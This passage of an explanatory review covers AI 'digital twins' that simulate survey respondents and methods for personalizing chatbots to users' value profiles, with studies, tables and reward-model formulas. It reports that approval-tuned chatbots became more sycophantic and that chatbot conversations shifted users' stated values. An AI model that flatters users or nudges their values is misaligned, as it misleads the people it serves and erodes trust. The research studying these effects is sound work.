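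A system can match a population without any data on individuals. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that the average scores of personas played by ChatGPT came close to real survey averages. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses no interviews or individual records. In a test on opinion surveys, about 6% of respondents would have had to change their answers for the real results to match the simulated ones. Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, did equally well. Reproducing a national poll therefore doesn't show that any of a vendor's twins resembles the person it copies.

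### Results with newer models

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models. None did better overall than GPT-4.1, whose correlation rose to 0.232 when its answers were made as little random as possible. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality scores predicted from people's writing. Many models had a low average error only because their predictions stayed close to scores typical of the population.

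The best results so far come from a November 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' study, which used Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap each method closed between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency with which people repeat their own answers.

| What the model knew | Same answer as the person | Divided by people's consistency | Share of the gap closed |
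|---|---|---|---|
| No model, most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column separates the methods much better than the ratio does. Demographics added almost nothing, while the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of the gap. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers matched their own person's answers 73% of the time and a generic model's answers 64% of the time, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues had found. This is good evidence that a twin can capture something specific to the person it copies.

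The two studies probably differ mainly in how closely the new questions resembled the information the twins were given. The twins given survey answers predicted other answers from the same survey. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and contained evidence for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues, however, asked about new subjects. The newer model seems to matter less, since GPT-4o had already reached nearly 69% from the interviews. The figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because Park and colleagues have since removed 27 questions that resembled the interview's.

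Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 for the Big Five traits, but this can't be compared directly with 0.197 because, as Peng and colleagues point out, Park's team calculates correlations across each person's answers, not across people. As with Yun and colleagues' value profiles, a model can do well on this measure just by ranking the scores in the order typical of most people. Given only demographics, the model reached a correlation of 0.73, although its average error was no smaller than if it had given everyone the average scores.

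The twins did worst in five games about sharing, trust and cooperation with money at stake, where no version predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when incentives change. Three members of the team cofounded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after designing the study and collecting the data.

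### Cheap pretests and rare groups

The strongest argument for twins is cost. The machine-learning researcher Ambuj Tewari notes in AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. A company with twenty product ideas could use simulated customers to drop the worst ones, then spend its survey budget on the rest. If the simulation is wrong, the company may drop a good idea, but it will still survey real people before launching a product.

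*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs tested simulated shoppers. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, with 9,300 human respondents, the method reached about 90% of the reliability of a human survey. This figure is also scaled, and it concerns what people said they would buy rather than what they bought.

Adding more twins to a simulated survey does little to improve its accuracy, because they all share the same model and its mistakes. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. The simulation came within about two points of a real poll on President Trump's approval, a question pollsters ask constantly, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on less familiar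 questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Peng and colleagues estimate that the average of their twins' answers was about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people's answers.

Twins could also help researchers study rare groups. A researcher who has interviewed 30 beekeepers can ask their twins a hundred more questions without tiring the beekeepers. But the errors tend to be larger for some groups than others. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education or income. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Park and colleagues reduced the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7 by using richer information from interviews and surveys.

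A company can't easily correct these errors, because their direction varies. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the Pew report, Smith and colleagues found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups. Verasight's simulation shifted the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents toward an even split. A company would have to survey more beekeepers to find out in which direction its own twins err about them.

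### Speaking for people who weren't asked

Park and colleagues' participants agreed to take part and consented only to academic use of their data. Companies may build twins without the person's participation. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study*, a sales brochure, offers anonymized twins built from the observed behavior of more than 100 million American adults. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that firms could also build twins from the customer and loyalty-card data they already hold.

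A twin attributes specific opinions to a person, including on subjects they have never discussed, whereas a segment label such as a data broker's "Tough Times" gives only a crude description of them. The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may become better at imitating people's answers, but says a core purpose of polling is to ask real people what they think. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, acknowledges that existing standards do not fully cover the ethical problems AI raises.

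The harm is greatest when someone uses the answers to make decisions that affect the people the twins represent. About 45% of Toubia and colleagues' participants supported increasing deportations, while 74% of their twins opposed it. A politician who consulted only the twins would have overestimated the opposition, and the people who supported the increase would have had no chance to say so.

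## AI systems aligned to a user's value profile

Unlike a digital twin, which predicts what someone would say, an assistant has to respond to them, and the best advice about a career or a family quarrel may depend on what the person values. Most chatbots learn what counts as a good answer from the pooled judgments of many people, so they can give everyone the answer that suits the majority. Some researchers try to avoid this by learning the preferences of groups or individuals, while others give the chatbot an explicit profile of the user's values.

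### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers usually start by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

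Here r is an answer's score, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. With a gap of three points, it predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this formula is the binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options. The formula also resembles the model Kamakura and Novak used for value rankings, but their model allowed for several segments, while the standard reward model has one set of scores for everybody.

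### When people who disagree share one model

Suppose that 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of benefit, and the other 40% prefer B to A by 5 units. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores A higher, and the chatbot learns to give A. But the average benefit of A over B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4,

so giving everyone B would do more good on average. The comparisons show which answer each person prefers but not by how much. Rokeach's rankings had the same weakness.

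Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, information that affects people's choices but never reaches the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. A chatbot trained on all users' pooled choices will mention the grants less often, which spares the majority a slight annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

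Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks each answer by its average chance of winning against the others. This voting rule, called the Borda count, gives people a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

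People's mistakes can supply some of the missing information. If choices within each group followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the 60% with a weak preference would pick A only 73% of the time, and the other 40% would almost never pick it. A would win 44% of the comparisons, so the pooled model would favor B. But if everyone's preferences were ten times as strong, mistakes would almost disappear and A would win again.

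It is also debatable whether average benefit is the right goal. Averaging requires comparing one person's 5 units of benefit with another person's 1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes how to combine preferences as a social and policy question.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed the effect of pooling in a real dataset where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, but one trained on both kinds did so for 25.1%. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and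 judged answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the rate to 13.4% and made the model only slightly worse at identifying helpful answers. These raters differed in their instructions rather than their values, but pooling hides both kinds of difference in the same way.

### Learning groups or individuals

One remedy is to give each group its own scores and estimate which group a user belongs to:

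P(A over B | user) = Σ π_k σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)), with the sum taken over the groups *k*.

Here π_k is the probability that the user belongs to group *k*, as in the mixture models of value segments. In the example, a new user has a 44% chance of choosing A. If the user then picks B once, the probability that they belong to the second group rises from 40% to 71%, and their chance of choosing A next time falls to 22%.

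Groups with different tastes are hard to find if the data is anonymous. If each person makes one comparison and 60% choose A, there may be two groups with opposite tastes, or everyone may be slightly inclined toward A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that choices between two answers may not be enough to separate such groups and that richer questions, such as three-way comparisons, could help. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person is also useful.

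*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when groups have different preferences, a single reward model has an error that no amount of data or computing power can remove. Its method learns several sets of scores from ordinary comparisons, then weights each set using a small number of further examples with added context, such as the user's instructions. The paper reports that this matched methods that had far more detailed labels. However, two of the three training datasets mixed judgments made by different criteria, so the "groups" the method found may often be criteria such as accuracy or brevity rather than kinds of people.

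Other methods estimate a separate set of preferences for each person. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) score an answer by a weighted sum of two shared reward functions, with different weights for each user. Every new user starts with the same weights, which the researchers chose so that a few of the user's comparisons would be enough to adjust them. This resembles the hierarchical models of shoppers. The table shows how often three methods picked the answer a user had preferred. PAL, an earlier method, describes each user as a blend of a few typical sets of preferences. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbots' answers, and the Reddit data contains judgments of summaries.

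| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| PAL (shared prototypes) | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| Cai and colleagues (individual weights) | 65.3% | 69.7% |

The gain from individual weights was about one percentage point, and PAL did worse than treating all users the same. Part of the gain came from a newer model. With the older model that most of the rival methods used, individual weights reached 64.9% on PRISM.

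Cai and colleagues also report that the method was only about 38% accurate for the tenth of PRISM users it served worst, which is below chance. Some users probably have tastes that the method can't capture, but each user's test was short, so the lowest scorers will include many who were merely unlucky. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each test had ten comparisons, the worst tenth would still score about 37%.

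These tests use stored ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 of the people who had supplied the PRISM ratings two years earlier, to find out what they thought of the resulting chatbots. Each talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which, then rated them from 0 to 100.

| Version | Average rating compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|
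| Tuned on everyone's ratings, with extra learning from the user's own | +5.8 |
| Tuned on everyone's pooled ratings | +4.3 |
| Given a written description of the user | −3.6 |

Pooled tuning alone achieved three quarters of the gain, which suggests that people mostly like the same things in an answer. People liked the chatbot less with the written description than with no personalization, largely because the description led to shorter answers. But an average can hide a case like the Pell Grants, in which pooling does little harm to most people and a lot to a few.

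### Value profiles written in words

The individual weights in these methods are numbers that a user couldn't interpret. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used ordinary sentences instead. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model received only this description and predicted the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much the description reduced the prediction error, then compared this with the reduction from giving the second model the original ratings:

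share of information kept = reduction with the profile / reduction with the ratings.

The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in all four large datasets. Three contained people's opinions on political questions, hate speech and offensive chatbot conversations. The fourth contained moral judgments, with abstract values and duties in place of human raters. Demographic facts helped little except with the political questions, where they included the person's party or ideology and predicted answers better than the profiles did.

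The researchers also tested segments by choosing a few profiles and assigning each person to the one that best fitted their ratings. Two profiles kept 60% of the useful information for offensive chats and 51% for the political questions. With eight, the predictions were about as good as with a separate profile for everyone. The political segments largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the model's input did not include anyone's politics. The segments for offensive chats cut across every demographic group and differed mainly in how easily people took offense. For hate speech and moral judgments, segments kept much less of the information. A few segments can therefore replace individual profiles when people disagree along one or two main lines, but not when their disagreements are more varied.

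Many of these "values" are closer to attitudes. "High tolerance for offensive language" describes how someone reacts to one kind of text, so it unsurprisingly predicts their ratings of such text, but it is little help in predicting what career advice they would want. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, in which case the model may guess.

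### Choosing the values that matter to a question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, began with general values and then worked out which ones applied. They took the profiles from survey answers rather than inferring them from behavior. A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans had completed the 57-question Schwartz survey, and each person's scores showed how important each of the 19 values was relative to that person's average. The researchers used 152 of these profiles, chosen to be as different as possible.

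For each question, a language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies that rating by the value's importance to the user and selects the two values with the highest products. In the table's invented example, someone asks whether to take a demanding job far from their ailing parents.

| Value | Importance to the user | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
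| Caring | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Personal security | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Tradition | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |

The system would base its advice on caring and personal security. It would ignore tradition, the user's most important value, because the question doesn't involve it. It would also tell the chatbot to give achievement less weight because it is relevant but matters less to this user than most other values.

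The researchers then applied the selected values in three ways. The simplest was to name and define them in the chatbot's instructions. The second added activation steering, which changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. For each value, they computed the average difference between the model's internal states for answers that express the value and answers that don't, then added this difference to those states. The third combined the instructions with fine-tuning. For each value, they trained a small set of extra weights on pairs of answers so that the model came to prefer the one expressing the value.

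These methods were tested on dilemmas that a language model had written so that two values conflicted. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The correlations below measure how closely the ranking of values by these ratings matched their ranking in the user's profile, counting only values relevant to the dilemma. GPT-4o rated the answers' reasoning from 1 to 5.

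| What the chatbot had | Correlation with the user's profile | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts added almost nothing. The two selected values worked better than the full profile, but some of that advantage came from an instruction to give certain values less weight, which the full-profile version lacked. These results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but the four versions that didn't alter the model ranked in the same order with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

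With the best method, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on which value the user put first, and it was generally lowest for users who prioritized self-enhancement values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' default answers favor caution and concern for others, so advice that serves ambition goes against their training. The method still improved answers for these users.

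The people who supplied the profiles never saw the answers. The researchers measured whether an answer expressed a user's priorities, rather than whether the user liked it, because people may like an answer for other reasons. But a chatbot told to emphasize caring can score well on this measure by doing so, even if its advice is no more useful to the person who asked.

In a separate check, 51 people read answers written with and without the selected values. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the selected values at an average of 4.62 in the personalized answers and 4.44 in the ordinary ones. This difference is very small, given that the method had almost tripled the correlation according to the automatic rater. Fine-tuning might have produced a more noticeable difference, but the check didn't include it. Another group of readers rated the reasoning in the fine-tuned answers nearly as high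 as in the ordinary ones (3.88 against 4.10), so GPT-4o may have scored that reasoning too low.

### Whose values prevail after several turns

Poole and Jahanbakhsh judged single answers, but people usually discuss a difficult decision at greater length. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a second language model playing the user. Each conversation involved a conflict either between self-direction and security or between universalism and power. The researchers steered the assistant toward one value while the simulated user argued for the same value or the opposite one.

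A probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to estimate which values it is expressing, tracked the assistant's position. Without steering, all three assistants favored self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the assistant and user pushed in opposite directions, the value the model already favored prevailed in 39 of 48 combinations of model, conflict, steering method and direction. It made little difference whether the assistant or the user was pushing toward that value.

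The results for users who agreed with their assistant are more troubling for personalization. In one set of conversations, a Llama model was told to favor power and talked with a simulated user who also favored it. The assistant moved toward power for the first three or four turns, then drifted back, and by the seventh turn it favored universalism again. An ambitious user could therefore get advice that suited them at first and then changed direction, with no sign in the fluent text that the personalization had worn off. Activation steering generally held its direction better, but in some conditions it made the assistant repeat itself endlessly.

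The users were simulated, and they may be more or less persuasive than real people. The probe was only moderately accurate on labeled texts, and the researchers didn't check it against human judgments of the conversations. The three assistants were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The study is therefore better evidence that a single-answer test can miss this kind of failure than of how common the failure is in current chatbots.

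### When the conversation changes the person

The user's priorities can change too. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants answered 19 questions from the Schwartz survey, with different questions each time. Before writing about the second dilemma, three quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values.

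People who talked with a chatbot shifted toward personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) and away from social ones (conservation and self-transcendence), compared with those who only read the summary. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, depending on the chatbot, which is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentiles. Most of it came from higher scores for self-enhancement. The difference had disappeared after the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot.

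The design rules out some simple explanations, because everyone faced the same kinds of dilemma and answered the same survey, and the researchers varied the order of both. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted. But the conversations took a median of nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra thinking time may have contributed. People probably weren't just absorbing the chatbots' own values, since self-enhancement was the group of values that Poole and Jahanbakhsh found hardest to bring out in a model's answers.

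The survey asks people what they are like in general, not what matters in the dilemma they have just read, yet their answers shifted within minutes and returned within the hour. If a value is an enduring belief, the conversation probably changed which values were on people's minds rather than the values themselves. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the values active at the moment of a decision best predict it. A system therefore has to choose between matching someone's lasting priorities and matching the ones that will guide their next decision.

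Profiles built from chats are only modestly accurate, and the system that builds them also measures people while it is influencing them. Collecting more conversations reduces random error, but it won't remove a shift that every conversation causes in the same direction. If the system then tailors its advice to the shifted profile, it could reinforce a priority that it helped to create. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, since it measured the effect of only one conversation. A company could still guard against it by asking people about their values when they aren't using the chatbot.

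A value profile needs updating because people's values shift over the years, but some evidence suggests that stated preferences last long enough to be useful. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, people may agree too readily with their own words, and 47% changed the text when they had the chance. The statements were also about chatbots' behavior, a narrower subject than a person's values.

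### Respect, flattery and missing considerations

One argument for personalization is that an ordinary chatbot suits people who share its default priorities better than people who don't. Pooled training can make this worse for a minority. *PAFO* (2026) observes that even a personalized reward model tends to learn the majority's preferences if its training data is mixed. Sorensen and colleagues give an ethical reason to use values instead of demographics. People don't choose their age or birthplace, but they can reflect on their values and endorse or reject them, so it may be fairer to treat people according to values they endorse.

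One objection is that a system trained to please each person will flatter them. Kirk and colleagues found that the tuned models were more sycophantic than the others and more inclined to act like a friend, by about half a point on ten-point scales. Users rated such answers higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. Ratings given straight after a conversation, like engagement data, can't show whether the flattery did any harm later. The version tuned on pooled ratings had much the same problem, so the cause is training on people's approval, whether or not the system also learns about individuals.

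Advice matched to someone's values can also leave out what they most need to hear. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, a user who gives security a low priority may get advice that plays down risk. That advice fits the profile, so it will count as a success in the evaluation, but a good friend might mention the risk because the user tends to overlook it. Someone who always gets advice based on their existing priorities has fewer occasions to reconsider them. Liscio and colleagues note that a model may reasonably present a contrasting value, because hearing the other side's reasons can soften people's views of their opponents. A system could present every serious consideration and use the profile only to decide how much space to give each, but none of these studies tested whether users would prefer that.

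Misreading a user's values does the most damage when the user doesn't know about the error. If a system wrongly records that a person cares about safety and gives them cautious advice, they may conclude that their plan is dangerous. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recommend telling users when an answer is tailored to their values. They also hold that a profile should be used only if the user has consented and can withdraw that consent, partly because another party could use the same profile to persuade the user.

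### Asking people and letting them edit

Asking people directly would avoid many of these errors, and most people seem to prefer it. Kirk and colleagues had participants judge six ways of personalizing a chatbot. Methods in which people rate answers or state their preferences averaged 74 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological characteristics averaged 53. Participants found the inference methods more useful than comfortable, so some might accept them to avoid the effort of answering questions. The participants also weren't choosing between real products.

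People who are asked about their values have little reason to misreport them if the answers affect only their own assistant. They might still do so to look good to themselves, or because they fear that a company will use the profile for something else. If developers instead pool everyone's choices, a person can gain by exaggerating their preferences.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a system could draft a profile from someone's past judgments and let the person revise it. They compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until the two agree. Editing a profile is useful only if it changes the system's behavior in the way the user expects. In their tests, another language model correctly identified which of two profiles had produced a given prediction between 80% and 96% of the time,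 depending on the dataset, so the wording of a profile generally had a sensible effect. Human users may find it harder to recognize a profile's effects, as did the people who adjusted several value sliders for their social media feeds.

A fluent explanation can also persuade people to edit a profile in the wrong direction, as may have happened in Yun and colleagues' study. A safer system would ask for the user's own ranking first, then show where its inference differs and the evidence it used. It could keep the two versions separate and use the user's own unless they decide to change it.

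In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people most liked the version that stored what it had learned about each user as numbers with no readable meaning, and least liked the version with an editable description. If that pattern holds for newer models, companies will have a commercial reason to choose profiles that users can't inspect. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results give some hope of avoiding this choice, because their system starts from 19 named values that a person could read and change, even when it uses fine-tuning to apply them. It could also show the two values it has selected before giving advice, so that the person considering a job far from their parents could say that achievement matters more this time.
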